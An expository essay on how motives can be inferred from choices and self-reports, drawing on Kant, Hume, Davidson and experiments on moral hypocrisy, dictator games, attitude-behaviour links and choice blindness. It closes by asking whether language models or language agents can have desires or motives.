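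In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson explained an action by pairing something the agent wants with her belief that the action would serve it. He later argued that we can't first find out what a person wants and then what she believes, because the same action fits many different pairs of desire and belief. Beck gives an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi. Sam may want wasabi and believe that this is wasabi, or he may want avocado and believe that this is avocado. In the second case, he won't want wasabi if someone offers it to him tomorrow.

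The problem also arises when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the donor pays £30 a month whenever the value she expects from it is higher than that:

probability that the food arrives × value to her if it arrives > £30

A donor who pays to send food might think it 90% likely to arrive and value its arrival at £40, or think it 30% likely to arrive and value its arrival at £120. The expected value is £36 in both cases, so she pays either way. She cares three times as much about the food arriving in the second case, but nobody could tell from her payment which case is true.

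Further choices can help. Davidson drew on a method that Frank Ramsey devised in 1926 for working out beliefs and desires together from choices between bets. In a simplified version, the donor's friends offer her a choice between winning £100 if the food arrives and winning £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she would value the money equally in either case and chooses the first bet, she thinks the food is more likely than not to arrive. That rules out the pair with 30%. But her friends have to assume that her choices fit together in a fairly rational way, and Davidson thought that nobody could interpret another person without assuming something like this.

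Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices wouldn't reveal preferences even to someone who knew all the agent's beliefs, because preferences and beliefs are necessary for a choice but not sufficient for it. Habit seems to be an example. If the donor hasn't thought about her monthly transfer for years, this month's payment may reflect neither her current expectation that the food will arrive nor the value she now puts on it.

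Even if her friends establish that she values the food's arrival at £40, they still don't know whether she values it because she pities the hungry or because she thinks she owes them help. Davidson also pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The donor may want to feed people and believe that her payment will feed them, but pay only because a colleague is looking.

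### Kant's doubt and Hume's reply

Kant's shopkeeper charges honest prices, which is both his duty and good for his trade. Kant concludes that the man acted purely from self-interest, but the benefit to his trade shows only that he had a selfish motive available. He might have been honest without it. Kant can stipulate the motive because he invented the shopkeeper, but a customer who knows only the prices can't infer it.

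Velleman explains Kant's contrast using two shopkeepers who both give correct change. One wants to attract customers, while the other would prefer to cheat them and refrains only because it is forbidden. They behave the same way in ordinary trade, but might behave differently with a tourist who doesn't recognise the coins and whose ship leaves in an hour.

Kant doubts that even a case like this could make us certain, because a hidden impulse of self-love might still be the cause. This doesn't threaten his moral theory, because he thinks reason tells us what we ought to do whether or not anyone has ever done it from duty. For example, we would owe our friends sincerity even if there had never been a sincere friend. He mentions that other philosophers have more cynically attributed everything people do to more or less refined self-love.

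Hume had already replied to two versions of this theory in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. According to the first, all kindness is a conscious fraud meant to put other people off their guard. Hume thinks that anyone who believes this has either a corrupt heart or a habit of generalising carelessly from the frauds he has met. According to the second, people can be sincere while unknowingly seeking only their own gratification. This version is harder to refute because even an honest statement of one's motives doesn't count against it.

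Hume replies that compassion and gratitude plainly appear to differ from selfish passions, so anyone who claims they are really the same has to prove it. He accepts that in physics the true cause is often far from obvious, but he thinks the simplest and most obvious cause of a passion is probably the true one, because intricate reasoning has too little force to produce strong emotion. He compares the idea that it could to supposing that the tiny wheels and springs of a watch could move a loaded wagon.

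Hume admits that people often hide their main motive from themselves, but says they do so out of vanity, never because the motive is too intricate to notice. A man whose friend and patron has died may flatter himself that his grief is wholly generous. If the friend had instead been poor and depended on him, the man would have lost no protector, and anyone who called his grief selfish would have to invent some far-fetched interest to explain it. Hume keeps the grief the same and removes the advantage, much as Kant removed the benefactor's sympathy.

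Hume gives the example of a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. A defender of universal selfishness could propose a simple motive, that she nursed the child to escape her own dread. Another of Hume's arguments answers this. Hunger makes us want food before we have learned that eating is pleasant, and praise pleases only people who already have some vanity. Similarly, the mother would hardly have dreaded the child's death unless she already cared about the child.

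This argument shows that people can't want only pleasure, because many pleasures depend on wanting something else first. It doesn't show that kindness is one of the things people want first. Hume relies on appearances for that claim, and on a comparison with revenge. He observes that nobody doubts a vengeful man can ruin himself to hurt an enemy. If revenge can aim directly at another person's harm, he sees no reason why friendship can't aim directly at another person's good.

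Hume's preference for obvious causes may seem to conflict with his account of calm passions. The student who stayed in to revise thought reason was the obvious cause, but on Hume's account her motive was a desire she hadn't recognised. He could answer that wanting to pass a test is a simple motive, even if a calm one.

A definition can also make everyone selfish. Sen observes that if we say people prefer whatever they choose, and then call satisfying those preferences their own utility, a saint and a miser both maximise their own utility. Nothing either of them did could show otherwise, so we learn nothing about their motives from this conclusion.

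Hume and Kant can both be right. Hume argues that kindness is often the most probable explanation, and Kant denies only that we can be certain. But Hume's reply doesn't rule out a selfish motive for the donor, because wanting a good reputation is a simple motive, and one that vanity would lead her to hide from herself.

### Situations that separate motives

Her friends can narrow down her motives by asking when the possible motives would lead her to act differently. Suppose she can easily afford to give and faces three situations. In the first, a collector comes round the office and her colleagues see what she gives. In the second, she receives a donation envelope and believes nobody could find out whether she used it. In the third, the collector stands at the main door in front of her colleagues, but she can leave just as conveniently by a side door without anyone noticing. The table lists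 invented predictions for someone with only one of the motives.

| Motive | Public collection | Anonymous envelope | Unnoticed side door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern: she wants hungry people to eat | Gives | Gives | Gives, at the main door or later |
| Duty: she thinks she ought to give | Gives | Gives | Gives if she thinks she ought to help the hungry; may use the side door if she thinks only that she mustn't refuse a request |
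| Reputation: she wants others to think well of her | Gives | Keeps her money | Uses the main door if she wants admiration, the side door if she only fears looking mean |

If she gives at the public collection, her friends learn almost nothing about her motive, because all three motives predict it about equally well. They would learn no more from watching her do it every month for nine years. The envelope is much more useful because it separates reputation from the other two motives.

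The side door is less useful by itself, but it divides two of the motives into narrower ones. If she uses both the envelope and the side door, she probably thinks she mustn't refuse a request. If she keeps her money in the envelope test and uses the side door, she probably fears looking mean. But if she uses the envelope and walks out past the collector, she could be moved by concern or by a duty to help the hungry, and repeating these three situations will never show which.

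To separate those two, her friends would have to see whether she keeps giving once she is convinced that she has done all that morality requires. They can't arrange this as easily as an envelope, and they would probably have to ask her whether she was convinced.

Most people have several motives, so it also matters how much each one contributes. If a donor gives a hunger charity £30 in public but £20 in an anonymous envelope, reputation accounts for £10 of the public gift only if her motives add together. An audience might also make her think less about the hungry, in which case reputation would account for more than £10.

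Kant's doubt about motives applies even when a gift is anonymous. A donor who uses an envelope to hide her gift from colleagues still knows she gave it, and she may give because she likes to think of herself as generous. Experimenters have tried to vary the influence of this motive too, by making it easier or harder for people to deceive themselves about what they are doing.

The envelope also works only because her friends had already thought of reputation. Any set of choices will fit some motive that nobody has considered, so they need a list of motives worth testing before they can design a useful test. They can get much of that list from what people say. Sen thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people through introspection and conversation, and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from their choices.

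Suppose the donor mentions that her grandmother survived a famine as a child. She may be wrong about whether this influences her giving, but her friends now know of a possible motive that they would never have found in her bank statements. They could test it by telling her about a malaria charity that she agrees would save more lives for the same money, and seeing whether she moves her £30.

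## Studies of what people say, do and know about their motives

Psychologists and economists can create situations in which someone who wants to be fair and someone who wants to look fair would act differently. The donor's friends could only wait for such a situation to arise. Researchers have also compared people's stated morals with their conduct, and asked people to explain choices whose causes the experimenters had arranged.

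### A coin flipped in private

For *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to herself and the other to a second participant she would never meet. One task offered chances to win a prize, while the other was dull and had no reward. The second participant, who didn't exist, would supposedly believe that chance had decided who did what.

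In the first study the instructions didn't mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the better task, although only one person said afterwards that this was the moral choice. In the second study the instructions suggested that a coin flip would be fair, and participants could flip a coin in private. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would favour nine or more of ten flippers only about 1% of the time, so some participants probably ignored the result, flipped again, or decided afterwards what heads meant. In a third study, participants were more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task.

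Flipping the coin and then ignoring it makes sense for a person who wants the prize and also wants to seem fair, a motive that Batson and colleagues call moral hypocrisy. Someone who wanted a fair outcome would have obeyed the coin, while wanting only the prize would have given them no reason to flip it. The result is better evidence about the group than about any one participant, because around five of the ten flippers would have won honestly and nobody knows which ones.

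Participants who took the better task after a flip also rated their conduct as more moral. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether the honest winners had raised the average and found no support for this explanation. They also found no support for the idea that people cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards.

Since the participants flipped the coin alone, they may have been trying to look fair to themselves. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways a person could do this, by misperceiving what she did as moral or by avoiding comparing it with her standards. When participants faced a mirror, which tends to make people compare themselves with their standards, those who flipped the coin took the better task only about half the time. This suggests that those who flipped it without a mirror had been avoiding the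 comparison.

*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reached a different conclusion from three studies with 256 people. Participants were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide how much money each person got only if they could fudge the result. If they had been deceiving themselves about wanting a fair procedure, they should also have accepted a coin they couldn't fudge. Alternatively, people may flip the coin hoping to win honestly, and look for excuses only when they lose. On any of these accounts, deciding to flip is weak evidence that someone wants a fair outcome, but the accounts differ on whether a flipper who claimed to want one would be lying.

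### Paying to leave unnoticed

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, used a standard experiment called the dictator game. One person, the "dictator", divides $10 between herself and an anonymous receiver, who has to accept whatever she decides. The average gift is usually 20% to 30% of the money. This looks like concern for the receiver, who can't reward or punish the dictator.

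Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10 with a receiver. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never learn about the game. Someone who cared only about her own money would do better to keep all $10, and someone who cared about the receiver's money would do better to keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 took the $9. When the experimenters repeated the study with 21 more people, nine did. Across both groups, 43 people had decided to give something, and 17 of them took the $9 instead.

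The dictators might have left because they disliked being responsible for the decision, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. To check, Dana and colleagues ran a private version with 24 dictators. The receiver would get any money with a note thanking him for his time, so he would never know that somebody had chosen to give it. Dictators with either motive should still have taken the $9 and left, but only one of the 24 did. So most of those who left the ordinary game were probably worried about what the receiver would think of them.

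The paper suggests a formula for this worry:

U = X − m − α|μ − m|

Here U is how good the outcome is for the dictator, X is the sum she starts with, m is what she gives, and μ is what she thinks the receiver expects. The number α measures how much it bothers her to depart from that expectation. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the receiver expects $5. If α is above 1, she gives $5, and U is 5. If α is below 1, she gives nothing, and U is 10 − 5α. If she leaves, U is 9, because the receiver doesn't know about the game and so expects nothing. She should therefore leave whenever α is above 0.2, whether or not she would have given money if she had stayed.

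But 26 of the 43 who had decided to give stayed and gave an average of about $3.60. According to the formula, anyone who would give more than $1 should have left, so many of them must have had some other motive. In the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something even though the receiver couldn't have thought badly of them. They may have cared about the receiver's welfare, cared what the experimenters thought, and/or wanted to think of themselves as generous. This experiment can't separate those motives.

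The option to leave, which resembles the side door in the donor's office, made the difference in motive much clearer than the sizes of the gifts alone would have. Dictators in the repeated study initially gave $2.67 on average, compared with $1.79 in the private game, but with so few people this difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Imagined and real choices

In the dictator game, the experimenters inferred motives from conduct. Other researchers have asked how well people's moral statements, including what they say they would do, predict their conduct.

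FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and introduced them to a stranger who would supposedly receive 20 electric shocks, but who was working with the experimenters. Before each shock, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 would prevent it. They then watched the stranger's hand react on a video, which was really a recording of earlier shocks. At the end, the experimenters would multiply participants' remaining money by a random number, up to £200.

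Another 26 people read a short description of this choice and imagined making it. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people who faced the choice kept £12.52. Only 7% of those who imagined the choice said they would keep any money, but everyone who faced it kept some. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

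Different people made the imagined and the real choices in this experiment, so the gap doesn't show that anyone broke their word. Those who read the short description were also asked about the money as a whole, whereas the real choice came in 20 small steps. Somebody who would refuse £20 to let a stranger suffer might still hold back 60p at a time. Participants who suspected that the shocks were fake would have had less reason to pay. But FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 who believed most firmly still kept £11.75 on average, so disbelief probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

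Their second study changes how we should interpret the first. Fifteen new participants met the stranger, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as the people who had faced the real choice. Two less realistic versions, a longer written description and the same 20 decisions without the meeting or the sample shock, gave results in between.

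The study had groups of 15 and 20 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference between imaginary and real stakes. Still, the result suggests that people predict their own behaviour badly when a question leaves out most of what will influence them, and much better when it includes more. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* also found that people judged a real dilemma differently from an imagined one, and suggests that emotion explains part of the difference. People who think about a choice calmly may not foresee how they will feel when they face it.

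### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the most famous example of a gap between words and deeds, people behaved better than their stated policy. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when many Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people. In *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) he reported that only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places they visited had turned them away. About six months after each visit, he wrote to ask whether the business would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. More than 90% of the 128 replies were refusals.

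LaPiere's study has serious flaws as a test of whether attitudes predict behaviour. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, so LaPiere may have compared one person's attitude with another's conduct. Almost half of the businesses didn't reply. The couple were well dressed and friendly, and often had a white professor with them, whereas people reading the letter would have relied on their image of Chinese people in general. It is also easier to refuse a hypothetical guest by letter than to turn a couple away in person.

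These flaws illustrate how a candid person can give different answers. The letter asked about a whole group of people and the clerk met two of them, so the clerk could honestly have given one answer on paper and another at the desk.

### Why specific attitudes predict better

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research on attitudes and behaviour and doubted whether attitudes predicted behaviour much. The correlations he found were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. A correlation of 0 means that attitudes have no linear relationship with behaviour, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

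Stephen Kraus (1995) combined 88 studies in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* and found an average correlation of 0.38. Suppose that half of a group say they favour giving blood, and half of the group give it. With a correlation of 0.38, 69% of those in favour would give blood, compared with 31% of the others. Saying that one is in favour would then be evidence of giving blood, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. This is much more informative than the donor's claim to care about honesty, which nearly everyone would make.

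Kraus also looked at eight studies that compared general and specific attitudes toward the same behaviour. The average correlation with what people did was 0.13 for general attitudes and 0.54 for specific ones. On the same assumptions as before, these correlations correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3.

Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) showed the effect particularly clearly by asking married women about contraception and finding out two years later whether the women had used the pill.

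| Attitude they asked about | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

A woman could strongly approve of birth control and not use the pill because she wanted a baby, had a medical reason to avoid it, or preferred another method. None of these reasons affects her answer if she is asked only about birth control, but she has to consider them all if she is asked about using the pill in the next two years. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had argued in 1977 for the general rule that an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same action, directed at the same thing, in the same setting and at the same time.

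Questions asked close to the act also tend to predict behaviour better because there is less time for people's minds or circumstances to change. A meta-analysis by Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín (2006), with 4,598 participants, found that attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were stable and came easily to mind. Attitudes came to mind more easily when people had direct experience of the thing in question. For instance, someone who has collected money in the street probably knows better than a newcomer whether she would do it in the rain.

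General attitudes still have their uses. A single act depends heavily on chance circumstances, such as whether the donor has cash on her when a collector approaches, but these tend to cancel out over many acts. Suppose that an attitude has a correlation of r with each of k acts, and that the acts have an average correlation of ρ with one another. If we count each act equally, the correlation between the attitude and the total is:

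r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If an attitude has a correlation of 0.2 with each of ten acts, and any two of the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the attitude has a correlation of 0.46 with the total. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman (1976) also found a stronger correlation with the total than with single acts when they gave residents of an American town several chances to help the environment, such as signing petitions and recycling. Residents' environmental attitudes had an average correlation of about 0.29 with the single acts and a correlation of 0.62 with the total.

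So if the donor's friends want to know whether she will sponsor a colleague's run on Friday, they should ask her about that. If they want to know whether she will be generous over the next ten years, a general question about her values could be quite informative. But the more specific the question, the less useful the answer is as evidence of her motive. "I will send £30 on the first of the month" may be an excellent prediction, but it is equally compatible with pity, duty and vanity.

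A correlation also doesn't show that the attitude produces the conduct, because people may adopt attitudes that justify what they already do. Experiments that change people's intentions and then measure their behaviour are better evidence of causation. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 such experiments and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions led to a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Intentions do seem to affect behaviour, but less than the correlations suggest.

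### Ethics professors

If thinking carefully about morality makes people act more in line with their principles, we might expect to see this in ethics professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors in five American states for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), which they published in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. Of the 980 professors they approached, 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked them to rate various acts on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then to report their own behaviour. For some acts, the researchers could also check what the professors had done.

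In this survey, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors. But ethicists were not clearly less likely to say they had eaten it at their last evening meal. The figures were 37% for ethicists, 33% for other philosophers and 45% for the remaining professors.

The professors' views did help predict their behaviour. Across all three groups, 27% of those who disapproved of eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of those who didn't disapprove. A professor's opinion of meat predicted whether she ate it at dinner better than whether she taught ethics did.

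The results for email were worse. Over about a year, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors up to three messages that seemed to come from students. Professors who thought it was bad not to consistently answer students replied to 63% of the messages, and the others replied to 61%. The professors' estimates of their own reply rates were hardly better predictors, with a correlation of only 0.14 with their actual replies. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student and received all three messages, only 31% answered all three. Some professors later explained that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

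Charity is another example of the rule about specific attitudes. The professors' ratings of giving away 10% of one's income did not correlate with how much they said they had given. Their answers about what percentage a typical professor should give did correlate with their reported giving, at 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for everyone else. However, a professor who gave 3% may have decided that 3% was about right because she gave that much.

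When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined the different acts, the correlation between attitude and behaviour was between about 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the group and the method, and the ethicists did not stand out. These figures are lower than Kraus's average, perhaps because most of the questions were fairly general and the survey often recorded only one instance of each behaviour. There is also little variation for attitudes to predict when nearly everybody does the same thing. For example, around 96% of the professors whose records Schwitzgebel and Rust could check had voted in the 2008 presidential election.

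The survey relied on self-reports for most behaviours, some of which were false. Among ethicists who didn't appear on the American Philosophical Association's membership list, 44% claimed to be members. The survey also can't show whether ethicists would behave worse if they had never studied ethics.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. According to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, they concluded that ethicists held stronger moral views but didn't differ from other professors in their moral behaviour or in how closely it matched their views. The exception was vegetarianism, which was more common among the ethicists. This might mean that moral reflection sometimes changes what people do, or that vegetarians are more likely to become ethicists.

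### Explaining one's own choices

The email results show that people can be wrong about what they do. The donor's claim that she gives *because* it is right also requires her to know what caused her to give.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out on a table. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position apparently had a large effect. None of the shoppers mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when the experimenters asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost all said no.

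Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices using common beliefs about what usually influences people. They described an experiment in which students read about a woman applying for a job and judged her in several ways. Different students received different details, such as whether she was attractive, had good grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The experimenters compared the groups to work out how much each detail had changed the judgments. The students' estimates of what had influenced them were mostly poor, and closely resembled guesses by outsiders who had only heard the experiment described. The estimates were accurate for judgments of the woman's intelligence, where it was obvious that grades would matter.

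We would expect this if the students were inferring what had probably influenced them rather than observing it. People who explain themselves this way will often be right, because common beliefs about causes often are. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this, and also accepted that people know more than observers about what they are feeling, attending to and planning to do.

Critics have questioned whether the shoppers were wrong. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) point out that if the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right, and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse, they would tend to end up with the last pair. Position would then influence the choice only by affecting the order in which they compared the stockings. A shopper who said that her pair had seemed softer might be correctly reporting the immediate cause of her choice, even though the pair was no softer. Eliot Smith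 and Frederick Miller (1978) also objected that experimenters discover such effects by comparing groups of people, and no participant has seen the other groups. We can't fairly expect a student to know how she would have judged the applicant if the coffee hadn't spilled.

### Defending a view one never held

Lars Hall and Petter Johansson avoided some of these problems by changing the choice that people had to explain. In their first such experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at a photograph the experimenter handed them. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph of the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps when they happened, a failure psychologists call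 "choice blindness". Some justified their supposed choice with features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, then tried this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Half rated general principles and half rated topical issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper with some of the original statements stayed stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. A person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers,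 two of them reversed.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually because they thought they had misread the question. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and found that 53% of participants had clearly argued against their original view at least once.

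Some of the people who missed reversals had real opinions on the question. The experimenters left out answers at the neutral midpoint, and the missed reversals had moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points. People with stronger opinions on a question were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else. Politically active people, however, were more likely to notice at once when the questions concerned topical issues than when they concerned general principles.

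Hall and colleagues conclude that moral attitudes may be much more flexible than surveys assume. Participants may instead have trusted the page because it showed a rating in their own handwriting. Most people can think of something to say for either side of a difficult issue, and participants' arguments for the reversed answer may have included considerations they found persuasive. Even so, the experiment shows that someone can give a fluent, apparently sincere explanation of a view she didn't express a few minutes earlier. The fluency of the donor's explanation is therefore little evidence to her friends that it is true.

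### Whether these cases are fair

Experimenters chose all of these situations because they expected people to go wrong in them, as stage magicians do. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes how a magician can "force" an option on a spectator who then reports having chosen it freely. It would be as hasty to conclude from the experiment with identical stockings that people rarely know why they act as to conclude from magic tricks that people usually fail to see what is in front of them.

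A woman who leaves a meeting to collect her son from school knows why she left, because she made a plan, remembers making it and could have told somebody about it beforehand. Psychologists don't run experiments to check cases like this, so they have published many striking examples of people being wrong about their motives and far fewer of people being right. Their experiments can show that confident explanations are sometimes false, but can't establish how often people are wrong in everyday life.

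How an interviewer asks also makes a difference. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made the decision. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with this help and missed most of them without it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task or immediately afterwards. Someone who has just multiplied 24 by 36 in her head can usually list the steps. She is less likely to be accurate if an interviewer waits a week and asks why she used that method.

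But an unusual experiment may reveal a common weakness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains. People may also fail to notice, or prefer not to mention, the influences that matter most to the donor's friends, such as a wish for approval. The donor probably knows that she set up the transfer to send money to a famine charity, just as the mother knows that she left to collect her son. It is much less clear that the donor knows how far her colleagues' opinion of her contributed. She would have to know what she would have done without that influence, and the students who read about the job applicant were poor at judging what had influenced them.

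The donor's statement that giving is right therefore gives her friends some reason to expect her to give, and they can predict better by asking about particular occasions. They should be more cautious about her explanation that she gives "because it is right", which is flattering and the first answer most people would think of. Suppose she is about to move to a firm where nobody will know about the charity. If her friends describe the new job in detail and she still expects to keep paying, her answer is better evidence than her explanation of the last nine years, and they can check it in a few months.

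## Whether these accounts apply to a language model

Suppose the donor's charity uses a language model to answer letters, and the model writes "I care about honesty" in a reply. The donor's friends could assume that she had motives, but nobody can assume that the model cares about anything.

A language model has a motive only if something in it steers what it writes and does toward an end, and keeps doing so when the easiest way to reach that end fails. Its words reveal the motive only if the model would be less likely to write them without that motive. We would also need to know whether the motive belongs to the trained network, the character the network presents, or a single conversation. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, can want things.

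### Agents that act on their beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that a wide range of theories imply that some AI systems already have desires. They focus on language agents, programs that use a language model for reasoning and keep written records of the system's observations, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals, and the program adds to its memories as it moves around. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise as things happen.

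One inhabitant's opening text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited everyone in the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers. On the action-based theory, wanting to give a party is roughly a matter of behaving this way. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as acting rationally on them. They could also conclude that the agent wanted to give a party, because its conversations are hard to explain otherwise.

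Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor require an internal state that represents what the agent wants and causes its behaviour. The Smallville agent has an unusually literal one, because its goal is an English sentence that the program passes to the model when it plans. This makes Kant's method of removing a motive easy to apply, since we could delete the sentence, rerun the day and see whether any invitations go out. What the agent says it wants could also be good evidence, because the model could answer a neighbour's question from the same sentence that guides its plans. We know of no such link between an ordinary chatbot's claim to love honesty and its conduct.

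These theories may attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires and works out at each step what they would do. The characters seem to satisfy the theories too, but hardly anyone thinks they really want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a marionette, however lifelike, has no desires because the puppeteer's thoughts about its movements explain everything it does, and that the same is true of the novelist's characters. By this reasoning, the party-giver in Smallville has no desires if the language model itself has beliefs about what the party-giver would do next and these beliefs explain what the party-giver does.

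Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure about a language model on its own, whose desires may not be stable enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find the evidence about chatbots inconclusive. They don't think it matters that a chatbot can only write, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still want things. They mention bargaining games in which one of OpenAI's older models made higher offers after playing the other side. Newer agents that write software are more impressive, because they break a job into parts, test the results and try something else when a plan fails. But the user's prompt sets such an agent's goals, and unless developers add a memory, the agent keeps nothing from one session to the next.

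An agent can have a goal that came from somebody else. A nurse who gets her list of patients from a manager may still want to see them all. A stronger reason to doubt that a model has a goal is that a new prompt can replace it so easily.

### Whether desire requires consciousness

The party-giver may feel nothing about its party. If so, it has no desire to give one according to the hedonic theory, which explains desire by dispositions to feel pleasure. If we extend Schwitzgebel's view of belief to desire, the party-giver would be a borderline case, because it has some of the usual dispositions but not the conscious ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini name Smithies and Eden Lin among the philosophers who tie desire to consciousness, and call this a minority position.

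They argue against the hedonic theory partly by pointing out that someone could want to do her duty, and act on that desire, without any pleasure. They also think that if intelligent aliens made contact, we could know that the aliens had desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. That seems to describe correctly what we would say. But a defender of the theory could reply that we would be assuming that the aliens felt something, much as we do with animals.

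Many philosophers hold that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it. On some versions of this view, a language agent could have pleasures if it kept track of how far it was getting what it wanted. But this doesn't help the agent satisfy the hedonic theory, which explains desire by pleasure, because the explanation would then be circular.

The dispute matters less for motives than for desires. Even if desire requires consciousness, the sentence in the party-giver's file still sets a goal and helps cause the invitations. A charity's trustees who only want to predict what their model will do could set aside the question of whether it has desires. The question would matter more to them if they wondered whether frustrating the model could harm it.

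### Whose motive it would be

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, say that a chatbot plays a part. Before the user types anything, the network receives hidden text that describes a helpful assistant. It then continues the dialogue as someone who fits that description probably would. On their view, the network has no beliefs or goals of its own, and no true voice that a user could bring out.

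They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot, unless it records a choice somewhere, makes up each answer to fit the ones before. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, then regenerates the chatbot's reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The trustees could test an avowal similarly by asking their model whether it values honesty or kindness more, and regenerating the answer many times. If the answers varied, there would be little reason to think any of them reported a settled motive. If they all agreed, the model might have such a motive, or its training might only have fixed what the character says.

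Some users think they have found a self behind the character a chatbot plays. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) says that Nova was apparently a common name for chatbots that people believed they had "awakened". He calls such awakenings an illusion at best. The shared name is poor evidence of a hidden self, because models that learned from similar text could produce the same character in separate conversations.

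The comparison with acting is inexact, since an actor has motives of his own. A man who plays a thief doesn't steal from the audience, partly because he wants to keep his job. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a model has no further motives that could restrain its character. They accept that once role-play affects the world, for instance through email, it matters less whether an agent is acting for itself or only pretending to. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) adds that an agent that sends real emails for a user does fulfil its intentions and meet its goals. But he denies that these goals reflect any desire of its own, even a desire to help, because it has no body, personal history or autobiographical memory. He thinks a longer life and a persistent memory might change this.

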